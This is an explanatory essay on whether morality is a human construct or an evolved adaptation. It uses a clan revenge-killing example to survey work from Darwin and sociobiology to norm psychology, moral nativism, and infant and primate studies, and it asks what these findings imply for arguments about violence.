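# Is morality a human construct or an evolved adaptation, and what follows for arguments about violence?

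## What does it mean to call morality a construct or an adaptation?

People in every known society condemn some violence and accept or demand other violence. Researchers explain the moral rules behind this in two main ways. Some treat morality as a human construct that people made and each generation learns from the last, like law or money. Others treat it as an adaptation, a product of natural selection like fear or parental care. Many theories now mix the two, and even those that start from an inborn moral sense give culture a role in building on it, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Some people draw on these ideas to argue that nobody deserves blame for violence if it is natural, or that humans may drop morality when it suits them if they invented it.

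### The revenge case and some definitions

A community might punish anyone who kills a neighbour. But if someone from another clan kills a man's brother, the same community might expect the man to kill a member of that clan, not necessarily the killer. People would honour him if he did and despise him if he didn't.

This community is a composite, but the pattern is common. The anthropologist Leopold Pospisil, in *Feud*, describes customs that treat an injury to one person as an injury to the whole family, clan or village. Its members have a duty to avenge the injury and may kill any member of the offender's group. The rules can be exact. Among the Nuba of Sudan, a man had to die for a man and a woman for a woman, of roughly the same age, and a clan that took more than its due had to hand over a person for the other clan to adopt. Pospisil reserves the word "feud" for a chain of at least three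 acts (injury, revenge, counter-revenge) between groups within one larger political unit. He calls a single reprisal that both sides accept as final "self-redress", and the revenge case could be either.

The psychologists Karen Ericksen and Heather Horton found vengeance by kin groups in 90 percent of the 192 societies they studied, according to Broadstreet's blog article *Revenge*. The custom persists. Aslan, Siroky and Colombo report that about two-thirds of the civil wars of the past fifty years took place in countries where traditions of honour and retaliation regulate social life. *Toward the Evolution of a More Civil World* reports that all societies known to anthropology also have some peaceful means of trying to suppress violence, from gossip to formal judgement.

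Violence is intentional physical harm to another person, including killing. The word is descriptive, so calling an act violence leaves open whether it is wrong. Murdering a neighbour and killing someone to avenge a brother are both violence.

A norm is a rule about how to behave that members of a group know and enforce on one another. Enforcement can mean a disapproving look, gossip, exclusion or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) points out, physical violence, so violence can break one norm and uphold another. A norm is different from a habit. The sociologist Roger Gould found in court records from Corsica, an island famous for its vendettas, that vengeance for murder was rare. The Bedouin of Cyrenaica, in what is now Libya, held that the consequences of a killing depend on how the parties are related by descent. Peters, in *Some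 Structural Aspects of the Feud among the Camel-Herding Bedouin of Cyrenaica* (1967), found that this scheme did not predict events accurately. People can know a rule and sincerely believe in it but follow it inconsistently, so a count of revenge killings is a poor measure of how many people think revenge is a duty.

A moral judgement is a judgement that an act is right or wrong, and the person making it usually feels that it holds whatever the agent wants. Many norms, such as which way to face in a lift, involve no such judgement. In *Is Morality Innate?*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz uses emotion to tell moral norms from others. On his account, people have a moral attitude to an act if they would feel guilt or shame at doing it themselves and anger, contempt or disgust at others who did it, even as bystanders. By that test the duty of revenge is as moral as the ban on murder, because a man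 who fails to avenge his brother is ashamed, and neighbours with no stake in the quarrel look down on him. Philosophers who base moral judgement on reasoning would draw the distinction differently. But some distinction is needed, and Machery (2012), in *Delineating the Moral Domain*, warns against theories of morality that ignore the difference between moral norms and the rest.

An adaptation is a trait that exists because its effects helped ancestors reproduce, so a trait can be useful today without being an adaptation. A by-product is a trait that comes along with adaptations, although selection never favoured it for its own sake. Prinz's example is the flea circus, where the trainer coats a tiny ball with a chemical that fleas evolved to dislike. Each flea knocks the ball away, and the audience sees a game of catch, which fleas did not evolve to play. Cultural evolution is change in learned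 beliefs and practices as people copy, keep or enforce some more than others. Many researchers think that people tend to copy what most of their community does and what successful and high-ranking people do.

Retaliation shows why the definition of adaptation has to be strict. *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness* (2013) argues that revenge is an adaptation that deters attacks by lowering what the aggressor and any onlookers expect to gain from the next one. The Broadstreet article also says that retaliation deters attacks, but treats it as a pattern of behaviour that groups can settle into where no outside authority enforces the rules. So even if revenge deters attacks, that is consistent with both accounts. Telling them apart would require knowing whether deterrence helped vengeful people leave more descendants, helped the custom spread from clan to clan, or did both.

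### Reading as a model

Reading is a simpler and less contentious example of a cultural trait that rests on adaptations. Writing was invented too recently, and too few people could read until the last century, for reading to have shaped the human genome. Yet when literate people read, the same small region of the left visual cortex becomes active, whether the script is alphabetic, Japanese or Chinese, and its location varies by only a few millimetres. Damage there can leave a person able to speak, write and recognise faces but unable to read normally. A scientist who knew the brain scans but not the history of writing might well conclude that the region had evolved for reading.

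The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen, in *The unique role of the visual word form area in reading* (2011), explain this region's role in reading as recycling. The region belongs to a part of the cortex that evolved to recognise objects and faces. It responds to line junctions, shapes like T, L and Y that mark where the edges of objects meet, and it lies close to the areas that handle spoken language. Schooling retunes it to recognise writing. This has drawbacks or at least side effects. Dehaene, Cohen and colleagues (2015) report that in people who learn to read, the brain's responses to faces shift towards the right hemisphere.

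The brain has in turn shaped writing. All the world's writing systems use the same set of line junctions, in proportions that match those in natural scenes. But the brain region used for reading also learns pure conventions, for instance that "RAGE" and "rage" are the same word.

A trait can appear in much the same form in brains all over the world without being an adaptation, so a brain area specialised for moral judgement would not prove that moral judgement is an adaptation. A trait can also be entirely learned even though evolved capacities limit the forms it takes. Even if the duty to avenge a brother is a custom, for example, it may get its force from anger, grief and attachment to kin, which are much older than any clan's rules.

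### Three things that might have evolved

The claim that morality evolved can be about the capacity to follow norms, the capacity to make moral judgements, or particular norms such as a ban on killing.

The claim about following norms is the broadest. From an early age, humans pick up the rules around them, comply with them and press others to comply. Every society seems to have norms, although their content varies a good deal. Many researchers attribute this to a "norm psychology", a set of mental mechanisms that they believe genetic evolution has specialised for dealing with social rules (Heyes, 2023). Such mechanisms would work equally well for learning table manners, the ban on murder and the duty of revenge.

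The capacity for moral judgement is narrower, since it involves seeing an act as wrong rather than just against the rules. It might be an adaptation of its own, or a by-product of intelligent, reflective creatures using abilities that selection favoured for other reasons, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* explains.

Finding a particular norm in every culture, such as a ban on killing, would not be enough to show that it is innate. Prinz points out that nearly all cultures have fire, clothing and weapons, which nobody thinks are inborn. People everywhere face similar problems with similar minds, so they often reach similar solutions. A group whose members killed each other freely would soon fall apart, which may be reason enough for every group to have some rule against it. Prinz also doubts that a ban on harm is universal, because many cultures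 approve of war, beatings and painful initiations.

Either of these claims can be true without the other. If the capacity for moral judgement is an adaptation, people could still work out the content of some judgements by reasoning, much as they do in physics. If the capacity is a by-product, evolved emotions could still have shaped the content of people's judgements from the start. In the revenge case, the brother might have an evolved readiness to take on whatever duties his clan teaches, with nothing inborn about revenge in particular. Or his sense of duty might be a by-product of general intelligence, while an evolved desire for retaliation explains why so many clans have arrived at this same duty. Quite different evidence would support each explanation.

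### Three meanings of "construct"

The word "construct" is just as ambiguous. In its origin sense, a construct is something people made and pass on by learning. In its status sense, it is something whose truth or authority depends on human attitudes, agreements or standpoints. In everyday argument, the word often means that a rule is optional or arbitrary, so people could just as well ignore it or have a different one. Many quarrels about morality begin when someone shows that a norm is learned and then talks as if they had also shown that its authority depends on human attitudes and that it is arbitrary.

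People can learn a claim from others even if its truth does not depend on anyone's attitudes. Most people who believe that there is a prime number between 5,000 and 10,000 learned it from somebody, in a notation that humans invented. But the claim follows from a theorem, that for any whole number *n* greater than 1 there is a prime between *n* and 2*n*, and it would remain true if everyone doubted it. The same is true of the discovery in physics that there is no absolute simultaneity. A history of teaching and invention therefore does not settle whether the truth of moral claims depends on attitudes, though these examples do not show that moral claims resemble mathematical ones.

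Learning does not make a rule optional either, and revenge is the better example here. The Broadstreet article reports a mathematical model in which members of a large group meet in pairs. Both would do better if both cooperated, but each is tempted to cheat, and gossip spreads everyone's reputation. One stable outcome is a culture of honour in which members punish cheaters and cheat anyone who fails to punish. Nobody is born with this rule, but a member who gives it up alone becomes a target. In another stable outcome, people cooperate with everyone except known cheats, whom they avoid. So the group could have had a different norm, but no single member can safely abandon the one it has. This is a model, and the article's real-life comparison of vengeful Greeks with rule-abiding Swiss is impressionistic, but the logic does not depend on that comparison.

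On this model, learned rules also need not be arbitrary in the sense of being random. Ericksen and Horton found a strong correlation between blood revenge and the absence of institutional justice, and Dehaene and Cohen cite other researchers' cross-cultural analysis as a sign that the shapes of letters follow tendencies of the visual system. The brother would suffer badly for refusing to kill. This shows that his clan's norm has force, but it doesn't settle whether he really ought to obey it.

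### Where norms came from and whether they bind

An anthropologist visiting the clan asks why its members believe that a man must avenge his brother, which is a question about where the norm came from. The man himself asks whether he must, which is a question about whether the norm is true or binding on him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on evolution traces much confusion to the word "morality", which scientists use for facts about what people feel, judge and do, and philosophers use for how people ought to live.

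Thinkers have combined the answers in different ways. Sharon Street and Richard Joyce both begin with natural selection. Street concludes that values depend on the attitudes of those who hold them, while Joyce concludes that moral beliefs lack justification. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* examines whether biology supports their arguments. Sterelny and Fraser also begin with evolution, but argue that it vindicates only part of ordinary morality, which they tie to facts about cooperation. Thomas Nagel holds that people can discover truths in ethics, as in mathematics, by reasoning according to the subject's own standards. For the sociologist Émile Durkheim, acting morally meant following the rules of one's society, a framework that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science classes as relativist.

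| Main source of moral norms | Some moral claims are true whatever people think | Moral claims depend on attitudes, or lack justification |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Sterelny and Fraser (in part) | Street; Joyce |
| Learning and reasoning within cultures | Nagel | Durkheim |

Answering one question therefore does not settle the other, though the two are related. If there are moral truths and people can grasp them, then that partly explains what people believe. People might believe in equal human dignity partly because it is correct. Debunking arguments go in the other direction, and try to show that a belief is unjustified because its causes had nothing to do with whether it is true. Both kinds of argument need an extra premise about how moral beliefs connect with moral facts.

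### From Darwin to sociobiology

The modern debate starts with Darwin's *The Descent of Man* (1871). The philosopher John Stuart Mill had written that moral feelings are acquired but still natural, and Alexander Bain had written that each person acquires a moral sense during life. Darwin disagreed with both in a footnote that *Darwin Against Utilitarians* (2009) reproduces. He argued that social feelings are instinctive in other animals and saw no reason why they should not be in man.

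Darwin's main claim was that any animal with strong social instincts would inevitably acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed about as far as the human one. Social instincts make an animal enjoy company, feel some sympathy and help others, though only those of its own group. These instincts are always present, whereas hunger and vengeance are strong while they last but hard to recall afterwards. A man who remembers satisfying a passing desire at someone else's expense compares the faded impulse with the lasting social instinct, feels remorse and resolves to act differently. Darwin gave the example of a swallow that abandons its chicks to migrate, which he thought would be in agony when it arrived in the south if it had a human memory. Once people have language, the community can state its wishes and public opinion becomes the chief guide to conduct. Habit strengthens all these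 influences.

The account does not predict any one moral code. Darwin wrote that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. He also did not expect human sympathy to cover strangers. He thought no tribe could hold together if murder and robbery were common within it, but the same acts against another tribe might bring honour. One of his examples closely resembles the revenge case. A man in West Australia whose wife had died of disease told the local magistrate that he had to spear a woman of a distant tribe out of duty to his wife. The magistrate threatened him with prison for life. The man stayed, grew thin and could not rest. Eventually he disappeared, returning more than a year later in good health, and his other wife said he had done the killing. Darwin saw the man's distress as real remorse, arising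 from a rule the tribe held sacred.

By the definitions above, the social instincts are the adaptations in Darwin's account, and conscience looks more like a by-product of those instincts and a good memory. Culture supplies many of the rules, so the account does not fit neatly under either "construct" or "adaptation". Some of Darwin's supporting claims have not lasted, including his ranking of peoples from "savage" to "civilised" and his idea that children might inherit their parents' habits of self-command, but his explanation of remorse does not depend on them.

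Sociologists and anthropologists mostly took a different approach. Durkheim argued that moral rules come from society, and in 1934 the American anthropologist Ruth Benedict called morality a convenient name for the habits a society approves. Both conflated the origin of morality with its status. Fieldwork on how widely customs differ is good evidence that people learn much of their morality. It is weaker evidence that no custom is better than another, because when people disagree, some of them may be mistaken.

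Sociobiology, the study of social behaviour as a product of natural selection, brought biology back into the debate about morality in the 1970s. It drew on William Hamilton's 1964 account of how selection can favour helping relatives and Robert Trivers's 1971 account of how it can favour helping those who help in return. In 1975 the biologist E. O. Wilson proposed that ethics be "removed temporarily from the hands of the philosophers and biologicized." But Hamilton's and Trivers's theories explain helping, which is not the same as moral judgement. Prinz remarks that bees die for their colonies, yet nobody credits them with a moral sense.

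Later work has broken Wilson's claim into smaller ones. Machery and Mallon, in *Evolution of Morality*, distinguish three versions of the thesis that morality evolved and find two of them fairly well supported but of little philosophical consequence. They think the strongest version, the one philosophers care about, lacks support. According to a later discussion of their chapter, *Evolution of Morality* (2016), they accept that a general capacity for norms evolved but see no good evidence that selection produced moral thinking as a distinct kind of thinking.

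## Is the capacity for moral judgement an adaptation?

Hamilton's and Trivers's theories state fairly exactly when natural selection will favour an animal that helps another at a disadvantage to itself. Researchers disagree about whether selection also gave humans a capacity to judge acts right or wrong, or whether people built that capacity from abilities that evolved for other purposes.

### When selection favours helping

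Hamilton's rule deals with relatives. A gene that makes its carriers help others will spread if

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* the benefit to the recipient, both counted in expected offspring. The relatedness *r* is roughly the chance that the recipient carries the same gene through common descent. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Suppose that defending someone from an attack costs the defender one expected offspring and saves three for the person attacked. If that person is a brother, *rb* is 1.5, which is more than 1, so selection favours the defence. If he is a cousin, *rb* is only 0.375, and the benefit would have to be more than eight offspring before the defence paid.

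Reciprocity can make it pay to help someone unrelated. Let each favour cost the giver *c* and bring the receiver *b*, and let *w* be the chance, after each exchange, that the same two will meet for another. Two partners who help for as long as the other does will each gain *b* − *c* per round, over an average of 1/(1 − *w*) rounds. A cheat who takes the first favour and returns nothing gains *b* once, because the partner then stops helping. Reciprocity does better if

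(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*, which simplifies to *w* > *c*/*b*.

If a favour takes 1 from the giver and brings the recipient 4, reciprocity can survive against cheating only if the chance of another round is more than one in four. If the chance is one in two, faithful partners gain 6 on average and a cheat gains 4. If it is one in ten, faithful partners gain about 3.3, so cheating wins. This shows only that reciprocity can survive once it is common. A lone reciprocator among cheats gives the first favour and gets nothing back, so reciprocity may have needed help to get started, for instance from partners who were also relatives.

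Prinz reports that some game theorists argue that helping non-relatives must be cultural, since stingy genes would outcompete generous ones. That is a good argument against unconditional generosity, but it doesn't rule out genes for helping that stops when the partner cheats. Experimental games give Prinz better evidence for the role of culture. In the ultimatum game, one player offers another a share of some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Western players offer about 45 percent on average. When anthropologists took the game to fifteen small-scale societies, the Machiguenga of Peru offered 26 percent on average, and their most common offer was 15 percent. They farm small family plots and depend little on anyone outside the family. Even if people inherit a tendency to reciprocate, their idea of a fair share seems to depend partly on how they make their living.

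### Helping without judging

A mother can feed her child out of love without thinking that neglect is wrong. Avoiding an act is also different from condemning it, as incest shows. Inbreeding produces unhealthy offspring, so selection could easily have given humans and other animals an aversion to mating with close kin. But people don't need a moral rule against what they already find repellent, just as they don't need one against eating rotten food. Prinz cites Thornhill's (1991) survey, which found explicit taboos on incest within the immediate family in only 44 percent of a large and varied sample of cultures. Turning the aversion into a taboo takes punishment and shame.

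Animal experiments have the same problem. Church (1959) found that rats would stop pressing a lever for food if pressing it coincided with electric shocks to a neighbouring rat. Rice and Gainer (1962) hung a rat in the air, where it squealed and writhed, and other rats pressed a lever to lower it. Prinz argues that a companion's distress is a sign of danger and unpleasant to witness, so the rats may have acted only to end their own discomfort.

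Capuchin monkeys come closer to protest. Brosnan and de Waal (2003) trained them to exchange tokens for cucumber, and many refused the cucumber after seeing a neighbour get a grape for the same work. They might have been acting from a sense of fairness, but also from envy or a wish for grapes. In *Social interdependencies*, van Schaik, Brügger and Burkart (2026) think that the monkeys were reacting to poor treatment by an experimenter with whom they had a bond, and later work with chimpanzees supports this explanation. Whatever the reason, each monkey objected to its own treatment. A monkey would show evidence of moral judgement if it objected on behalf of another, or refused a grape because its neighbour had only cucumber.

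### Joyce on conscience

The philosopher Richard Joyce argues in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006) that selection favoured moral judgement itself. On his account, a moral judgement presents a requirement that a person cannot legitimately ignore, and whose force does not come from punishment, an institution's rules or the person's own desires. Joyce calls this force "practical clout" in a passage quoted in Stich's *Some Questions About The Evolution of Morality* (2008).

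Joyce argues that believing an act is forbidden helps even when sympathy and self-interest already discourage it, because the rewards of cooperation mostly come later, and a person who knows about them and wants them may still not act accordingly. With the numbers above and a one in two chance of another round, a faithful partner gains 3 now and can expect another 3 later, whereas a cheat gains 4 now. Someone who gives future gains less than a third of their real weight will cheat and end up worse off. Sympathy might prevent this, but it is weak towards people one dislikes and may vanish in a quarrel. A person who believes that cheating is wrong has a motive that depends less on mood, and may not stop to calculate. On this hypothesis, conscience evolved because it made our ancestors keep cooperating when cooperation benefited them.

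Stich doubts that guilt is as central as Joyce claims. People feel guilt after doing something wrong, which is too late to prevent the act. Expecting guilt could still deter them, but Stich does not recognise this motive in his own decisions to return a lost wallet or avoid a convenient lie, and students in his informal surveys mostly agreed. However, conscience could motivate people without relying much on guilt, so this objection does not refute the main hypothesis.

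Stich's other objection, which is stronger, is that cooperation is only one subject of norms. Most societies also have rules about what to eat, how to dispose of the dead and how to show deference, and these are as widespread as rules about returning favours. Stich sees no reason to give reciprocity priority in explaining the capacity behind them all. The duty to avenge a brother has all the clout that Joyce describes, yet people kill to fulfil it. Some adaptationists, including Christopher Boehm, Richard Wrangham, and Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban, accordingly start from punishment, coalitions or taking sides in disputes instead of reciprocity.

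### Tomasello on interdependence

The psychologist Michael Tomasello also ties morality to cooperation, but he derives obligation from working together. In *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016), he proposes that early humans came to depend on foraging with partners. Each then had a stake in the other's welfare but could look for someone better if the other was lazy or greedy. Partners learned that each role in a joint task has standards that apply to whoever fills it. Someone who did badly could therefore see a partner's protest as deserved. Later, as groups grew and competed, people extended this attitude to their whole group, and the standards became the norms of a culture.

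Some of the evidence comes from children. Warneken, Tomasello and colleagues (2011) found that three-year-olds share the rewards of a joint task equally with their partner. Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello (2012) found that five-year-olds try to manage their reputations, while captive chimpanzees shared food no differently when others were watching. Van Schaik and colleagues cite a partial exception in male vervet monkeys, which were kinder to infants when the mother could see them.

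Tomasello's theory explains well why people feel obliged to partners and fellow group members. It explains the ban on killing a neighbour better than it explains any concern for strangers, which fits the pattern Darwin had already noticed in the ethnographic record. But these children could have learned to share equally in their first three years, so psychologists would need to know what they had seen and heard before attributing the behaviour to an inherited disposition.

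### The analogy with grammar

Another argument for innateness starts from what children seem to know without being taught. The philosopher John Rawls suggested in 1971 that a person's moral capacity resembles a speaker's sense of grammar. Both allow people to judge an unlimited number of new cases, using principles they may be unable to state. According to the linguist Noam Chomsky, children hear too little language to work out its grammar from scratch, so they must be born with some of its principles. Susan Dwyer, John Mikhail and Marc Hauser have made similar arguments about morality. *Is Morality an Elegant Machine or a Kludge?* (Stich 2006) explains how these arguments can allow for moral disagreement. Some innate principles would allow several patterns, and a child's surroundings would determine which one develops, much as the language a child hears determines which word order the child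 learns.

Dwyer's version of the argument concerns the difference between moral rules, such as not hitting people, and conventional rules, such as not wearing pyjamas to school. Children begin to treat the two differently between the ages of two and three. Nobody explains the difference to them, parents punish both kinds of offence, and parenting styles vary widely, yet children all over the world seem to end up with the same distinction. Dwyer concludes that they are born with the capacity to draw it.

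Prinz agrees that this is the right kind of argument but thinks children have plenty of evidence to learn from. Studies of discipline show that parents tend to use force and talk about rights when a child hurts someone, and to explain social order when a child breaks a convention. Other children may laugh at a child in pyjamas but get furious at one who hits. A child who has never met an axe murderer can still work out that axe murder is wrong, because adults have said not to hurt people. To rescue the argument, nativists would have to find a moral distinction that children draw reliably but could not have learned from experience.

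Victor, a boy of about twelve who came out of a French forest in 1799 after apparently growing up alone, is a famous case of a child without moral teaching, though the case is hard to interpret. His teacher, Jean-Marc-Gaspard Itard, tested his sense of justice by punishing him for doing his lessons well. Victor had always submitted to punishments he had earned, but this time he fought and bit Itard's hand. Itard was delighted and called this proof of a feeling for justice. But by then Itard had long been punishing him for theft, and Prinz remarks that even rats can react violently when punishment replaces a reward they expect.

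### Morality as a by-product

Prinz's own theory is that moral rules come from emotions and learning abilities that evolved for other purposes. Humans are naturally fond of company, dislike seeing others suffer, get angry when thwarted and feel disgust at rot. Parents everywhere punish children to change their behaviour, and the children come to associate certain acts with bad feelings. They also copy adults' reactions. Prinz counts them as having a moral attitude once they feel these emotions about their own conduct as well as other people's. Society can attach these feelings to almost any act, which would explain why people in one community are ashamed of killing and people in another are ashamed of failing to kill.

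This theory predicts that the brain has no mechanism used only for morality. The main challenge comes from Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who used a logic puzzle to argue that people have a specialised ability to detect cheats. When people are told that any woman who eats salad drinks diet soda, they often fail to see that they should check the women who are not drinking diet soda. But when they are told that anyone who watches television must have a clean room, they immediately know to check whoever has a dirty one. Prinz objects that the first task is to test whether a generalisation is true, while the second is to find out who has broken a rule. People do equally well with prudential rules, such as unloading any gun kept in the house. One man with brain damage could still handle prudential rules but not rules about cheating. However, his injuries were extensive, and he also had trouble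 recognising social blunders and understanding words for mental states.

Shaun Nichols adds an explanation of how emotions could shape a culture's norms. In his study of some five hundred years of etiquette, rules against disgusting behaviour were the most likely to survive. He thinks that rules against causing pain spread in the same way, because people find violations upsetting and so remember the rules. Stich points out in his 2006 article that a norm could spread this way without helping anyone to have more children. An almost universal ban on some kinds of harm might therefore reflect an inherited dislike of suffering, even if selection never favoured the ban.

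The biologist Francisco Ayala traces morality to intelligence. In *The Difference of Being Human* (2010), he argues that ethical behaviour requires three abilities: to foresee the consequences of one's actions, to judge some things better than others, and to choose between courses of action. Pulling a trigger is not in itself a moral act, but it becomes one if the person can foresee that the bullet will kill somebody. Selection favoured foresight because it allowed people to make tools and plan, and once they were intelligent enough for that, they were inevitably able to evaluate their conduct as well. Ayala attributes the content of moral codes mainly to culture.

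Ayala's account plausibly explains why only humans, or very few animals, hold one another responsible for what they intend. It explains less well why people feel bound by their moral conclusions. Someone can judge one hammer better than another without feeling guilty about using the worse one. Psychopaths, who have a severe deficit in emotions such as guilt and fear, are also a problem for the account. They can have normal intelligence, yet Blair (1995) found that they failed to distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. If this is right, moral judgement requires some emotion as well as intelligence, but Blair's result relies on a test that other researchers dispute.

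### Inherited equipment or an inherited skill

Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich take a middle position. In their 2006 model, culture supplies the content of norms, and people learn them through innate mechanisms. An acquisition mechanism identifies behaviour that people around the child punish, infers the rule and stores it. An execution mechanism compares conduct with the stored rules and motivates people to comply, even when they have nothing to gain, and to punish those who do not. Emotions are involved at least in the urge to punish. People can also reach moral judgements by a separate route, explicit reasoning, perhaps without using stored norms or emotions.

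A boy growing up in the clan of the revenge case would hear his neighbours condemn a man who killed a fellow villager and despise another who left his brother unavenged. He would store both rules and, as an adult, feel bound by them and angry at anyone who broke either. The model therefore explains how people can condemn one killing and demand another without any inborn belief about killing. It does not explain why so many societies have arrived at these particular rules. Explaining that would take something like Nichols's emotional filter or the practical need to deter attacks.

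Part of the evidence for such equipment is that people enforce norms willingly and from an early age. Three-year-olds protest when a puppet plays a game differently from how an adult played it. Six-year-olds will give up something of their own to punish an unfair division between two other people. Adults in anonymous economic experiments punish at their own expense, even when the offence didn't harm them.

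Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, accepts most of these findings but explains them differently. All humans inherit simple processes, such as learning from reward and punishment, which do many jobs in many species. On top of these, children use reasoning and thinking about other minds to build an explicit understanding of norms, through conversation and other interactions with the people around them. Heyes calls the result a "cognitive gadget". It is specialised for norms, as the reading area of the brain is specialised for print, but cultural selection shaped it. If Heyes is right, each generation gives the next both the rules and much of the mental skill needed to use them.

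Even empathy may depend more on learning than it seems to. Heyes (2019), in *Is morality a gadget?*, suggests that newborns cry when they hear crying because they have learned to associate the sound with their own distress. They cry more at a recording of themselves than at another newborn, and less at a six-month-old than at a newborn. Many people instead take this crying as a sign of inborn concern for others. Heyes also cites an experiment in which adults grimaced while seeing someone smile, or smiled while seeing someone grimace. After only 16 trials, they tended to grimace at smiles and smile at grimaces. These results weaken one argument for innate morality, but they do not establish the gadget theory, and Heyes admits there that she had so far failed to find out whether morality is a gadget.

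### Are moral norms a natural kind of norm?

Edouard Machery accepts that humans everywhere have norms, but denies that they everywhere distinguish moral norms from other norms. He argues that this distinction is a historical invention that arose in some societies and that people learn as they learn other cultural categories. Part of his evidence is that words for "ought" and "good" are much easier to translate than the word "moral". A missing word is weak evidence, however, because people can have an attitude without having a name for it. In 2008, Stich similarly suspected that judgements of the kind Joyce describes are confined to Western and Western-influenced groups in fairly recent times. Joyce had cited the epic of Gilgamesh and the Egyptian Book of the Dead as early examples of morality. Stich replied that these texts show that people had precepts, but not that they thought of them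 in Joyce's way.

The psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues devised a test that does not rely on the word. They ask children how serious an act is and why, and whether it would still be wrong if an authority, such as a teacher, allowed it. Children typically answer that hitting would still be wrong, because it hurts, but that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine with permission. Reviews by Turiel and by Judith Smetana report this pattern across ages, social classes, religions and cultures. If this pattern holds up, it is good evidence that people everywhere recognise a class of rules that no authority can cancel.

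But these features do not always go together. Prinz's examples include Jews who think their dietary laws are binding only because God commanded them. Conversely, sawing off one's own foot for no reason would be serious, harmful and foolish no matter what anyone decreed, yet few people would call it immoral.

Daniel Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) tested kinds of harm that the studies of children had left out. For example, they asked adults about a ship's officer who whips a drunken sailor. Many who said this would be wrong today said it had been acceptable three hundred years ago, when whipping was normal practice at sea. Stich concludes that the moral/conventional distinction, as Turiel defined it, is a myth, though he calls this claim controversial. Some participants may have been excusing the officer as a man of his time rather than approving of the whipping. Even so, the results suggest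 that whether people condemn violence can depend on who authorised it, so it is risky to generalise from playground hitting to all harm.

This dispute bears on whether a specifically moral way of thinking evolved. If people do not everywhere treat moral rules as distinct from other rules, we lose one of the main reasons for believing that it did. Machery and Mallon (2010) do not accept that claim, but they do accept that a general capacity for norms evolved and that selection produced some ingredients of moral psychology, such as particular emotions. Heyes has since challenged the claim about a general capacity for norms, which leaves the claim about ingredients as the safest of the three.

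### Infants, helpers and hinderers

Infants have had less time to learn than three-year-olds, so their reactions could be better evidence of what is innate. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom (2007) showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that tried to climb a hill. Sometimes a helper pushed it up, and sometimes a hinderer pushed it down. When the infants could then reach for one of the two, all 12 of the six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper. Many people took this as evidence that babies can tell good from bad.

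A simpler explanation was that infants preferred the helper because the climber bounced at the top of the hill after being helped, and babies like bouncing. Scarf and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, found that changing when the climber bounced shifted infants' preferences. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, then tested bouncing against social cues and concluded that infants favoured the helper when the climber looked towards its goal, which would make the goal easier to understand.

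Attempts to repeat the original result have often failed. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone had detailed advice from Hamlin for *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), but only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. The largest test, *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), involved 37 laboratories and 1,018 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months. The researchers could include 567 of them in the analysis, and about 49 percent of those who saw the social version chose the helper, which is no better than chance. Given the size of that sample, the near-unanimous preference reported in 2007 looks like a large overestimate, at least for this task.

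Other tasks have produced stronger evidence that infants prefer helpers. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, used a puppet show in which one rabbit returned a bear's ball and another ran off with it. Of 24 infants, 22 looked longer at the helpful rabbit, for an average of 10.1 seconds against 6.6 for the other. The preference was less clear when one rabbit acted out of character at the end, after four consistent turns. Only 27 of 48 infants then looked longer at whichever rabbit was more helpful overall, and the statistical tests disagreed about whether there was any preference. When the out-of-character act came first, there was no sign of a preference. Woo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that still finds an overall preference for helpful characters after including failed replications.

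The youngest babies tested so far were five days old. *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (Geraci, 2025) reports three experiments in which newborns looked longer at one figure approaching or helping another than at one avoiding or hindering another, but only when the figures appeared to interact. In UBC's *Kindness counts*, Hamlin argues that babies this young sleep most of the time and see poorly, so they are unlikely to have learned the preference entirely from experience.

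That is a reasonable argument for some inherited bias in attention, but it falls well short of showing that moral judgement is inherited. A baby that looks at a helper may find the scene more interesting, or may be picking out a useful companion, which would have been beneficial long before anyone thought that hindering was wrong. These experiments do not show that infants blame the hinderer or would feel bad about hindering. The preference may also not be unique to humans. *The perception of prosocial agents by chimpanzees and humans* (2025) reports comparable sensitivity to helpful behaviour in both species, and suggests that they differ in how they act on it.

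### Other primates as bystanders and parents

The best place to look for animal morality is in how bystanders react to a conflict, because they have less to gain than the animals involved. Among chimpanzees, high-ranking males and old females sometimes break up fights between others, especially when a fight might escalate or the group is unstable, such as after newcomers arrive. When a male attacks an infant, most of the group usually responds with an outburst of alarm, protest and aggression. Baboons also notice how others treat each other. In one experiment, they looked longer when recorded calls suggested that a high-ranking female had submitted to a lower-ranking one.

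Such cases are rare, though, according to van Schaik and colleagues, who collected them. They know of no reports of primates reacting when a female abuses an infant, or when an animal fails to help a friend that has just groomed it. Even the uproar over infanticide may come from many animals each fearing for their own young. Primates may have the perceptual skill to follow what others do and still seldom impose a standard on them, because the animal that steps in takes a risk while the whole group shares the benefit.

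Van Schaik and colleagues therefore look for the origin of obligation in parental care. Parents have to feel an urge to provide for their young even when the young are out of sight. Parents and offspring also disagree about how much care is enough, so each has expectations of the other, and a young animal being weaned may throw a tantrum. In marmosets, small monkeys whose whole group helps raise infants, adults readily share food that the young find hard to extract, but not the same food when it is easy to get. According to this theory, the motives and hormones of parental care later came to support bonds between adults, first relatives and then friends. Grooming, for example, makes many primates more likely to help the groomer afterwards. Humans extended these expectations to whole groups because foraging made them depend on one another, and language let them turn expectations into explicit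 rules.

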